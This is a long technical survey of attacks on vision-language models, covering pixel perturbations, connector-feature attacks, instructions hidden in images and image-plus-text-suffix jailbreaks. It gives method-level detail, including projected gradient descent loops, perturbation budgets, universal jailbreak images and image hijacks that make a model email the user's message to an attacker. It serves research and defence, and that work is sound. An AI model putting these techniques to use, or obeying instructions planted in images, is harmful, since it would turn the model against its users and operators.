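# Where an attacker can act on a vision-language model: pixels, connector features, instructions in images, and text suffixes

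## How an image reaches the language model, and the four places to attack

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, extract numbers from scanned invoices and, increasingly, operate computers from screenshots. Many of the images these models process come from strangers. A stranger who controls an image may be able to make the model misreport it, break its safety rules or take actions the user never requested.

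The problem is older than VLMs. In 2014 researchers found that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could control the output of an image classifier. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a post for software developers, reprints the original example, in which a row of correctly classified pictures are all labeled "ostrich" after such changes. A classifier can only pick from a fixed list of labels, whereas a VLM can produce any text. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the model receives a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question, whether to stop or go. By changing only the picture, NVIDIA could make the model answer "eject", a response the system's designer probably would not have planned for.

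An attack surface is a point between input and answer where an attacker can influence the model. Images create four: the pixels, the features that pass from the vision component to the language model, written or drawn instructions inside the image, and an image combined with an optimised string of text. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens to an image before it reaches the language model.

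### From photograph to visual tokens

Suppose a user sends a phone photograph of a dog lying on stone steps and asks, "What is in this picture?" The software first resizes the photograph, a step attackers can also exploit. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the working size for Google's Gemma 3 models as 896 × 896 pixels. The software then cuts the resized picture into a 64 × 64 grid, which gives 4,096 patches. Each patch is 14 × 14 pixels and consists of 588 numbers.

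A vision encoder turns each patch into a feature vector. Gemma 3 uses SigLIP, a network with about 417 million parameters, trained to match images to their captions. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the dog's ear also contains information about the rest of the dog. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid from 64 × 64 to 16 × 16, and a linear projection maps the resulting 256 vectors to the width the language model uses for its own tokens. These 256 vectors are the visual tokens, and each summarises a square of 56 × 56 pixels.

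The trained module between the encoder and the language model is called the connector, though papers also call it a projector, merger or adapter. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe, in which developers join a separately trained encoder and language model with a connector, then fine-tune the connector alone or larger parts of the whole. Because developers reuse encoders, many products share a handful of public ones, and an attacker may already have a copy of that component. The language model's safety training also usually comes from text. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) identifies this imbalance as a main cause of safety failures, since pictures and sound offer a second channel for requests that the model would refuse in writing.

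Connectors come in several designs, and the design determines what an attacker can aim at.

The simplest connector is a linear layer or a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) that converts each feature vector separately. LLaVA, an open model that many attack papers test, made this design popular. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a model of this type that divides a 384 × 384 image into 27 × 27 = 729 patches. A two-layer MLP turns these into 729 visual tokens, each tied to a fixed position in the image. The tokens fill a reserved slot in the text sequence, and the decoder processes them the same way it processes words.

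A Q-Former instead uses learned query vectors that each attend to all of the encoder's output, so no visual token corresponds to a single part of the image. BLIP-2, the 2023 model that introduced it, has 32 queries and gives the language model 32 visual tokens, however many patches there were. Some other models use cross-attention, in which the language model's layers attend to the image features without taking them as input tokens. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists two of these models, OpenFlamingo and Otter, among common test subjects.

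Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, sends image features to the language model by four routes. In the first, a two-layer MLP compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token (Qwen, 2025). In the other three, separate mergers take features from intermediate layers of the encoder and add them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. These three routes adapt an earlier design called DeepStack.

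In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which stream decides the answer by recolouring one object in a photograph for some streams only, then asking about its colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later streams carried the new colour, and 5% when only the input stream did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring only the input stream changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring only the later streams changed none. But on synthetic stripe patterns, conflicting features in the later streams switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the input stream was clean and 81% when it was mildly blurred. An attack that changes only one stream could therefore succeed on one model and have no effect on a closely related one.

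### Models without a separate encoder

Some recent models drop the vision encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12B Gemma 4 model maps each patch of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model's input space with a single matrix of 35 million parameters. The larger Gemma 4 models still use a vision encoder of 550 million parameters.

Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder, so the language model's own layers have to do that work. Harwath and colleagues gave it the same images after different captions and compared the internal representations of the image layer by layer. The caption made almost no difference up to about layer 12 of 48, but after that the representations diverged quickly. The early layers therefore behave like an image encoder. An attacker who wants to shift image features in such a model can target those layers, but has no public encoder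 to practise on.

Instructions in images work only if the model can read them, and a model can learn to read without a pretrained encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) found that a pretrained encoder mainly supplies information about layout, above all the ability to read text in pictures. In the paper's small models, access to the image raised accuracy on digits in document answers from 62% to 90% with an encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without one. Large encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, had nevertheless acquired most of this ability through training.

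### Point of entry and point of aim

Each attack surface is defined by a point of entry and a point of aim. The point of entry is where the attacker's data goes in, which for a deployed VLM is the image or the text of the request. The point of aim is the part of the pipeline whose behaviour the attacker designs the input to control. Papers often speak of attacking "the encoder" or "the connector", but the attacker usually changes the image's pixels rather than anything inside the model. The changed pixels go through the same resizing, patching and encoding as any others.

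| Surface | Point of entry | Point of aim | What the attacker designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pixel perturbation | Pixels | The output text | Small pixel changes that make a chosen text likely (an output-space attack) |
| Connector features | Pixels | The features leaving the encoder or connector | Small pixel changes that move those features, without reference to the output text (a representation-space attack) |
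| Instructions in the image | Pixels | The language model's tendency to follow what it reads | A picture that carries a message, in words or symbols |
| Image with text suffix | Pixels and request text | The output text | Pixel changes and a string of tokens, tuned together |

The dog photograph shows the difference. Suppose the attacker wants the model to report a cat.

In direct pixel perturbation, the attacker chooses a target answer, a sentence about a cat, and adjusts the pixels until the model gives that sentence a high probability after the question "What is in this picture?" Because the attacker adjusted the pixels only for that question, the model may still correctly answer yes when asked whether there is a dog on the steps.

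To attack the connector features, the attacker records the visual tokens that a real photograph of a cat produces, then adjusts the dog photograph until its tokens resemble the cat's. The optimisation uses no question or answer, so the effect should carry over to questions the attacker did not foresee. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) did this in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* with a method called TokRA. In one of their examples, the model described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit steps from the original dog picture.

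An instruction in the image requires no optimisation. The attacker might add the label "cat" beside the animal (a typographic attack) or write an instruction to ignore the question and do something else (prompt injection). A person could read the text too, unless the attacker makes it small or faint.

Unlike the first three surfaces, the fourth, the text suffix, requires control over the request. If an innocent user types the question, the attacker has nowhere to put a suffix, just as the attacker in NVIDIA's traffic-light scene could alter only the image. An attacker who can write into the request would append tokens to the question and tune them together with the pixels. This attacker is often the user, trying to jailbreak the model, which means making a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. The victim is then the model's operator or a third party.

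In one borderline case, an attacker optimises an invisible perturbation until the model behaves as if it had read an instruction. Under the definitions above, this is direct pixel perturbation because the image contains no readable message, even though it has the same effect as prompt injection.

### The objective and the budget

Attacks that work by small pixel changes share one form, which Zhang and colleagues write for a source image x and a target t:

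minimise L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The changed image x + δ must also stay within this range. The loss L measures how far the attacker is from the goal, and the first two surfaces differ in the choice of L. If t is a text, L is the average negative log-probability of its tokens given the image and the question. If t is another image, L can be the negative cosine similarity between the visual tokens of the two images. For the fourth surface, the attacker minimises over the suffix as well as δ. To find a universal perturbation, the attacker uses the same formula but sums the loss over many questions or images and finds a single δ that minimises the total.

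When the attacker has the model's gradients, the standard solver is projected gradient descent. It computes how changing each pixel value would affect the loss, moves every value a small step in the direction that helps the attack, reduces any change larger than ε to ε, and repeats.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget ε of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most four levels, about 1.6% of the intensity range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. At 1/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by one level or leave it unchanged.

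Even bounds this small can matter, because they limit how far each value moves but not how many values move. An 896 × 896 colour image has about 2.4 million values, and the attacker may adjust them all together. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks meant to transfer between models typically use bounds of 8/255 to 16/255, or 3.1% to 6.3% of the full range.

The budget is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice, but it fits some situations poorly. An attacker who can place a banner advertisement on a web page has full control of one patch of a screenshot but cannot change the rest. If no person ever looks at the screenshot, invisibility gives the attacker no advantage, as NVIDIA points out. The budget usually doesn't apply to instructions in an image, because the attacker composes the picture freely. The practical limit is whether a bystander would read the message and object.

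### Access and transfer

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers. Grey-box access lies between the two and arises naturally with VLMs because of their shared encoders. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) studies an attacker who has only the vision encoder and can target any system built on it. The paper calls this setting white-box because the attacker knows the encoder completely. Jain and colleagues would call it grey-box because the attacker lacks the language model. Since papers can use these labels differently, comparing their results requires checking what each attacker could access.

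Dai and colleagues describe two routes for black-box attackers. They can query the model and adjust the input according to its answers, or they can build the attack on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one. The attack transfers if it also works on the closed model, whose gradients the attacker didn't have. Instructions in images largely avoid the difficulty of transfer because they rely on the target's ability to read, which any capable VLM has.

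### What counts as success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion for success, and studies use at least four criteria. The weakest is that the model gives any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). A stricter one is that the model gives the answer the attacker chose in advance. Jailbreak studies count compliance with harmful requests. Studies of agents, which are models that can call tools or click buttons, count unauthorised actions, such as creating a calendar entry that the user never asked for.

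An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the criterion for success, even when the images are the same. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on 469 pairs of source and target images at a budget of 4/255. The model confirmed that the attacker's target was present in 80.6% of the pairs. The figure fell to 38.2% when they also required the model to name the target as the main object and to deny that the original object was there. Either figure could be reported as the success rate, so a reader who wants to know whether the attack would fool a content filter needs to know which criterion the figure is based on.

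### Other ways to divide the field

Jain and colleagues' survey sorts attacks into four families by what the attacker wants. Of the 65 works whose experiments it tabulates, 20 attack integrity (wrong answers), 21 safety (jailbreaks), 14 control (injected instructions and hijacked tools) and 11 training (poisoned data and backdoors), with one work counted in two families. Of the same 65, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, and 7 use no visual input. By access, 36 works are black-box, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 mixed. The survey admits only peer-reviewed work, so these counts don't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks outside the laboratory. The small grey-box figure also depends on labelling, since the survey's matrix of techniques lists one poisoning method, Shadowcast, under all three access levels.

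Sorting attacks by goal helps a risk manager decide which harms matter, but it hides how the attacks work. The same optimisation over pixels can produce a false caption or a jailbreak, depending on the target text, and a defence that removes small perturbations would apply to both. Conversely, the control family groups a sentence printed in a picture with an invisible perturbation, though a filter that looks for text might catch the first and would find no text in the second. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that one attack often serves several goals, and they classify each attack by its primary goal.

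Sorting attacks by modality has a similar flaw. It groups the noise and the printed sentence together as "image attacks", but separates a harmful request typed into a chat from a photo of the same request on paper.

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) groups attacks by pipeline level: input, encoder, generator and output. This is closer to grouping them by what they target, but it also ties each level to the attacker's access. An encoder-level attacker has access to the encoder, and a generator-level attacker has access to everything. If an attacker optimises an image on a public encoder and then sends it to a closed product, the attack fits the encoder level when the image is made and the input level when it is used. Dai and colleagues classify attacks by three goals (jailbreaking the model, deceiving it and raising its running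 costs) and four kinds of manipulation, including typography. Their class of visual perturbations still merges output-space and representation-space attacks.

The four attack surfaces don't distinguish attacks by motive, so a prank and a medical misdiagnosis can fall in the same category. They cover only inference-time attacks, which *FreqDoor* (2026) distinguishes from training-time attacks that plant a hidden behaviour before release. They also leave out adversaries who want to read the visual tokens rather than steer the model. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026) reconstructed images from intermediate tokens. They recovered 21 of 24 short access codes from Gemma 4 and 22 of 24 from Fuyu, both encoder-free, but none from the encoder-based Qwen3-VL and InternVL. Removing the encoder for efficiency may therefore reduce confidentiality.

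### What each kind of evidence can establish

Experiments on open models measure the attacker's best case. They can show that a successful perturbation exists within a given budget, and how small that budget can be. Zhang and colleagues state that their figures exclude the extra perturbation needed to transfer to another model or to survive compression and rescaling, so 4/255 may not be enough for a usable attack. Failures are harder to interpret. Models looked robust at 4/255 because earlier methods had achieved little there, but a better objective later succeeded at the same budget.

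In prompting experiments, researchers put instructions in images and record what the model does. These experiments need no gradients, so researchers can run them directly on commercial products. They measure how often one version of a model obeyed specific messages. That rate may change with the wording or placement of the instructions, and the vendor can replace the model soon after the test.

Transfer tests on closed models are the only direct evidence that an optimised image threatens a system whose parameters the attacker has never had. A high success rate is informative, but the tester usually cannot tell whether a low one means that the model is robust, that the surrogate model was too different, or that a filter removed the attack before it reached the model.

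Reports from deployed systems show that a full attack worked at least once, from the planted picture to the leaked file or the wrong turn. They rarely include the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

Test results for a defence support claims only about the attacks the testers tried. They are stronger evidence if those attacks included an adaptive one, whose designer knew the defence and optimised against it.

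## Experiments on open models: changing pixels to control the output text

An output-space attack, such as the one that makes a model report a cat in the dog photograph, uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel value. Researchers therefore study these attacks mostly on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses a target text y, such as "A cat is lying on the steps", and the question q that the model will receive with the image. Projected gradient descent then repeats four steps, often hundreds or thousands of times.

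1. Give the model the image, the question and the target text together, and record the probability of each target token after the correct preceding tokens. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model never continues from its own guesses. Averaging −log p(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, q, x + δ) over the target's tokens gives the loss L, the cross-entropy.
2. Pass the gradient of L back through the language model, the connector and the vision encoder to the pixels. Each pixel value now has a number showing how a small change to it would affect the loss.
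3. Discard the size of each number, keep its sign, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget and the valid range of pixel values.

The update is δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε). With α = 1/255 and ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 might fall to 119, 118, 117 and 116 over four steps and then stay there, even if lowering it further would reduce the loss.

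Teacher forcing makes the loop practical because a single pass through the model scores the whole target. But when the model later answers on its own, it continues from whatever it has already written. If its first word is "The" instead of "A", the attacker has tuned the pixels to produce the remaining words after a word that the model didn't write.

Jailbreaks can avoid much of this difficulty because the attacker only needs to optimise for the first few tokens of the answer. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with more of it on its own.

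### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

A simplified model shows how invisible changes can add up. Suppose the score that favours "cat" over "dog" is a weighted sum of pixel values, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, and lower every other value by the same amount. Each change then raises the score, for a total increase of 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157, or about 2.4. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this multiplies the odds of "cat" by about 11, which would raise a probability of 10% to 54%.

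Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of values, which gives √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157, or about 0.006. This is why a model can ignore ordinary camera noise and still fail against a perturbation no larger than the noise. A real VLM is far from linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation that holds for small steps, and projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after each step.

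An attacker cannot change text gradually, for example by making a word 1% more like another and checking whether the loss falls, because the model accepts only whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible strings of 20 tokens. The attacker can use gradients to find promising substitutions but has to test them one by one, and a substitution predicted to lower the loss may raise it.

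There are far more possible images than short strings of text, but images are easier to search because the gradient gives a usable direction almost everywhere in the space. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) counts about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images of 224 × 224 pixels, against 10¹²⁸ strings of 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000.

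Carlini and colleagues tested whether the text attacks of the time failed because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small language model, produce a rare token, so every task had a known solution. They then ran two published attacks on the same tasks. The stronger attack, ARCA, solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5% under the same two conditions. The failure of a text attack was therefore poor evidence that a model was safe, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better optimisers would break text-only models too.

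### An attempt to prove the difference

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, offer a mathematical argument that images are the weaker channel. It compares certified radii. A certified radius is a size of change below which a model's output provably stays the same. The guarantee covers a smoothed model, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer. For images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the radius is

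R(image) = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely next token under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For text in which the attacker swaps words for synonyms, the noise has a different, staircase-shaped distribution with a parameter ω between 0 and 1, and the radius is

R(text) = max{ ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ω), −ln(1 − p_A + p_B)/ω }

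Wang and colleagues conclude that R(image) is always smaller than R(text), so disturbing the output takes a smaller change to the image than to the text.

The conclusion doesn't follow without further conditions. With σ = 1, ω = 1, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, all of which the paper's assumptions allow, the image radius is about 0.25 and the text radius about 0.22, the reverse of the claim. The proof derives its inequality from the limit in which p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0, but it also restricts p_A to between 0.6 and 0.9, where that limit is not very informative. It then uses a Lipschitz condition to justify assuming that the encoder generally enlarges perturbations, but that condition only sets an upper bound on how much the encoder can enlarge them.

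Even a correct inequality would have limited meaning, because one radius measures distance in pixel values and the other in word embeddings, so the two aren't directly comparable. A smaller guaranteed radius also doesn't imply an easier attack, and real text attackers don't restrict themselves to synonyms. In the paper's supporting experiment, random image noise shifted the output probabilities more than synonym swaps did, but the sizes of those two changes aren't directly comparable either. The case that images are easier to attack rests on the gradient argument and on experiments that ran both image and text attacks.

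### Attacks tuned to one question

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, with projected gradient descent. They started from an image of random noise, set no effective limit on the change, and optimised for up to 500 steps to make the model open its reply with a toxic phrase. The attack succeeded in every attempt on all three models. The better of the two text attacks made Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, produce toxic words in at most 8% of attempts.

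A reply counted as a success if it contained the chosen toxic word anywhere, which is a generous criterion. In the text experiments, one reply passed the same test with a swear word followed by an explanation that it was a joke. Still, the images needed little change. The average distortion, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other models. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, but the average distortions it reports differ by a factor of three to five.

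In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) studied an attacker who plants an image for other people's models to read and who, unlike a jailbreaker, has a reason to hide the noise. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open captioning and question-answering model with 9 billion parameters, and limited pixel changes to 1/255 or 4/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the whole target caption.

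With 500 iterations at 1/255, the model produced the caption "Please reset your password" for 51.7% of the images, but it produced a longer false claim about vaccine side effects for only 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 83.8%. Long targets are harder because every token must be correct. If a model had a 95% chance of sampling each of 20 tokens correctly, it would complete the sentence only 36% of the time.

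The number of iterations mattered as much as the budget. On 100 images at 1/255, the attack succeeded on none of them after 10 iterations, 56% after 500, and 83% after 5,000. Spoiling the caption without choosing a new one took far fewer iterations. An untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the correct caption instead of lowering it on a chosen one, cut the CIDEr score (a measure of overlap with human captions) from 84 on clean images to 39 in 10 iterations. At 4/255 and 500 iterations, the score fell to 1.7, lower than the 3.0 that Schlarmann and Hein got by assigning human captions to images at random.

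By 2025 the same approach could produce almost any output on newer open models. Wang and colleagues report that plain projected gradient descent failed on LLaVA when they tried to force exact sentences from random pairs of image and question. They blame the projection, which interrupts the gradient at the edge of the budget, and the many local optima of a loss over long sequences. Their method, VMA, replaces the pixel value with

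x′ = x_low + s(z) · (x_high − x_low)

where x_low and x_high are the smallest and largest values the budget allows, s is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1, and z is a free variable. The image can never leave the budget, so VMA needs no projection. It updates z with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square.

VMA succeeded about 90% of the time on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL across five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences. The published success rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. The conference version, *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, adds an evaluation on 1,000 random combinations of prompt, image and target.

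Wang and colleagues call VMA the first method to control each output token precisely. But Schlarmann and Hein had already obtained exact captions in 2023. Their iteration counts suggest that exact sentences take a great many steps, which may be another reason plain projected gradient descent failed. VMA's clearer contribution is its range. At 4/255 it made the four models comply with between 88% and 99.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set. It made them refuse at least 88% of harmless questions, and deny the presence of a visible object in at least 99% of cases. In another test it suppressed the token that ends an answer, and more than 70% of the attacked images kept the model writing up to the 10,000-token limit.

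Some of these figures should be compared with their no-attack baselines. LLaVA already complied with 43% of the AdvBench requests when the image was clean. The hijacking test measures whether an attack makes the model perform a different task from the one the user requested. In one of the three task pairs, the judge (GPT-4o) marked 81% of Phi-3's unattacked answers as successful hijackings, because a classification and a short caption can look alike.

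The "privacy breach" test also shows less than its name suggests. VMA requires the target text in advance, so the attacker must already know the personal details that the model will output. In the paper's examples, four models return the same biography for the same photograph. This could spread private or invented claims about a person, but it doesn't extract anything from the model.

### One image for many questions

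All these attacks optimise the image for one question. This matters little to a jailbreaker, who types the question and can optimise a new image for each one. It is a serious obstacle for an attacker who posts an image online, because the victim may ask for a caption, a translation or the price of an item in the picture.

TokRA avoids the problem because its loss contains no question. Output-space attackers instead use universal training, which minimises the summed loss over many questions. The target text may be the same for every question or vary with the question. The attacker hopes that an image trained on a large, varied set of questions will also work on new ones, much as a model trained on many examples does.

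Qi and colleagues produced a broad jailbreak using only 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. They ran 5,000 iterations of projected gradient descent to optimise an image so that MiniGPT-4, when given it, was likely to produce those sentences. The optimisation included no text instructions. They compare the method to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen model to a task by optimising its input instead of its weights.

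They then paired the image with 40 harmful instructions, drew ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. The image increased compliance even on subjects that the 66 training sentences did not cover. The model complied with requests about violence or crime 50.1% of the time when shown a benign picture of a panda, and 80.0% of the time when the same picture was perturbed at 16/255. Compliance with requests for disinformation rose from 48.9% to 58.9% at the same limit, and to 91.1% with no limit on the change. The high starting rates show that MiniGPT-4's safety training was thin, so the experiment is better evidence of how such an image generalises than of how well it would overcome strong training.

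Later in 2023, Bailey, Ong and colleagues applied universal training to more precise goals in *Image Hijacks*. They trained images on a LLaVA model with 52,000 everyday instructions. One image had to make the model answer everything with a fixed sentence that sent the user to a malicious download, and they tested this attack on 1,000 other instructions. Another image had to make the model copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker. Unlike VMA's privacy test, this second attack could expose something the attacker doesn't know, because the target output contains a blank that the model fills from the conversation.

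Bailey and colleagues also wanted an image to make the model behave as if it had been told that the Eiffel Tower was now in Rome. A list of target answers would not have worked, because the false fact leaves most answers unchanged, such as the capital of the United States, so the list would contain almost no information about it. Instead, they gave the model the false statement as text, recorded its full probabilities for every token, and trained the image to reproduce those probabilities without the statement. The strongest image also affected related knowledge, and the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

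| Budget | Fixed sentence | Leak of the user's message | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Optimised text instead of an image | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not tested |

The first three attacks almost never succeed at 2/255 but are reliable at 4/255, while the false-fact attack needs changes that a person would notice. Schlarmann and Hein succeeded at 1/255 with a fixed prompt, which suggests that an attack needs larger pixel changes to work across many prompts, although the two studies used different models and targets. Attacks can also work when the attacker controls only part of the image. A square of 60 × 60 pixels in a fixed position, covering 7% of the image, produced the fixed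 sentence 95% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the image.

Both teams also ran a text attack with the same goal, which provides the comparison missing from the theoretical argument. Qi and colleagues optimised 32 text tokens, the same as the number of visual tokens MiniGPT-4 receives, against the same 66 sentences. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and ended with a higher loss than the image attack at 16/255. It raised compliance with disinformation requests to 68.9%, but compliance with requests involving violence and crime fell from 50.1% to 24.0%. On a separate benchmark of prompts that invite toxic continuations, 54.8% of the outputs were toxic with the text attack, about the same as the 53.6% with the image at 16/255.

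Bailey and colleagues used a stronger text optimiser, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and found that the gap between text and image attacks depended on the goal. GCG almost never produced an exact output, often because the model wrote the right sentence and then kept going. For jailbreaks, however, its success rate was 82%, higher than that of the image attack with either a 4/255 limit on pixel changes or no limit. They suspect that the image trained without a limit made the model repeat the agreeable opening from the image's training data without going on to answer.

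They also gave GCG 32 tokens, reasoning that LLaVA turns an image into 32 tokens. An encoder with 14-pixel patches turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256, so the text attack was more constrained than the paper implies. Carlini and colleagues' conjecture was therefore well supported for jailbreaks within months. Image attacks still worked clearly better when the attacker wanted exact control of the output, though Qi and colleagues warn that better text optimisers may narrow the gap.

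The broadest universal training covers several models as well as many questions. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) trained an image to make the model begin every answer with the same phrase of agreement. For each iteration, they picked a question at random from a set of 100 harmless and 50 harmful ones. *VisInject* (2026) reuses the method and attributes the attack's independence from the prompt to this averaging over questions.

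On SafeBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the image raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2–3% to 48.3% on both Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL. On Phi-3.5 the rate reached only 20.5%, half of what Rahmatullaev and colleagues got by starting the model's answer with the phrase. A second version, which drew the target at random from a set of agreeable phrases, raised the rates to 65.0% on Llama, 72.9% on Qwen2-VL and 93.4% on Phi-3.5, probably because the model could no longer satisfy the objective by learning one phrase and ignoring the request.

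These numbers depend on the judge. Rahmatullaev and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and showed it only the answer. In their test of a different attack on Phi-3.5, Llama Guard and SafeBench's own panel of judges gave success rates of 16.1% and 3.8%, respectively.

To make one image work on several models, Rahmatullaev and colleagues trained it on the summed losses of three models and tested it on a fourth. Joint training often helped on the models it included. An image trained on Phi-3.5, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA reached 95.6% on LLaVA, against 43.2% for an image trained on LLaVA alone. On the model left out, the rate stayed within about two points of its normal level, except when that model was LLaVA, where it rose from 18.5% to 31.4%. Bailey and colleagues had a similar result in 2023, when an image trained on two models worked on both but never on a third. So far, it has been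 much easier to make one image work across many questions than across many models.

### What white-box success establishes

White-box experiments give an upper bound on what attackers with less access can achieve at the same budget, but only if the optimiser comes close to the best perturbation, which it often doesn't. For example, Schlarmann and Hein would have reported 12% instead of 83% if they had stopped after 100 iterations.

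Carlini and colleagues say they measured worst-case behaviour and had no particular attacker in mind. A practical attack has to meet conditions that laboratory tests leave out. The image must still work after it is saved as a file. Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that rounding the pixel values to whole numbers could break an attack, and they had to add random noise during training to prevent this. They also list their attack as imperceptible, but they allowed changes of 0.1 to 0.5 in the model's input scale, which is 13/255 to 64/255 even if the scale runs from −1 to 1. The attacker must also anticipate the user's question and know which model will read the image. Wang and colleagues name poor transfer between models as the main limit on VMA in practice.

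The last condition is sometimes easy to meet. Bailey and colleagues point out that many applications run on open models, and that an attacker who learns which model an application uses can download the same weights. The white-box setting may describe real attackers on those products quite well, and the only remaining protections are those the developer has placed around the model.

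## Experiments on open models: attacking encoder and connector features

Representation-space attacks, which target the features output by the encoder or the connector, do not require the attacker to guess the user's question. They also take less compute, because the attacker needs gradients from only the visual part of the model. In the four open models that *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* covers, the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

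### The loss over visual tokens

Let zᵢ(x) be the visual token at position i for image x. The attacker can push every token away from its clean value (an untargeted attack) or pull it towards tᵢ, the token at the same position in a target image. Most recent attacks measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. With N tokens, the attacker minimises one of these:

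L(untargeted) = (1/N) Σ cos(zᵢ(x + δ), zᵢ(x))

L(targeted) = −(1/N) Σ cos(zᵢ(x + δ), tᵢ)

Suppose an image produces only two tokens of two numbers each. The dog photograph gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the cat photograph gives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each dog token has a similarity of 0.6 with the cat token in the same position, so the targeted loss starts at −0.6. If the attacker changes the dog photograph's pixels until its tokens are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), both similarities rise to 0.8 and the loss falls to −0.8. The same change would achieve little in an untargeted attack, since each token still has a similarity of 0.96 with its clean value.

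Many attacks compare a single summary vector per image instead of every token. In the example, the dog tokens average (0.7, 0.7) and the cat tokens (0.5, 0.5). These averages already point in the same direction, so an attack that aligns them could not improve the match, even though neither token matches its target. CLIP, the encoder family behind many open VLMs, produces a summary vector called the class token, but LLaVA and similar models don't pass it to the language model.

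### From shared encoders to patch tokens

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2024) showed early on that an attacker could jailbreak a VLM with access to its encoder alone. The attack splits a harmful request between text that is harmless by itself and an image optimised so that its features match those of a harmful picture. In InstructTA, a targeted method from the same period, the attacker guesses the user's instruction and compares features that depend on it.

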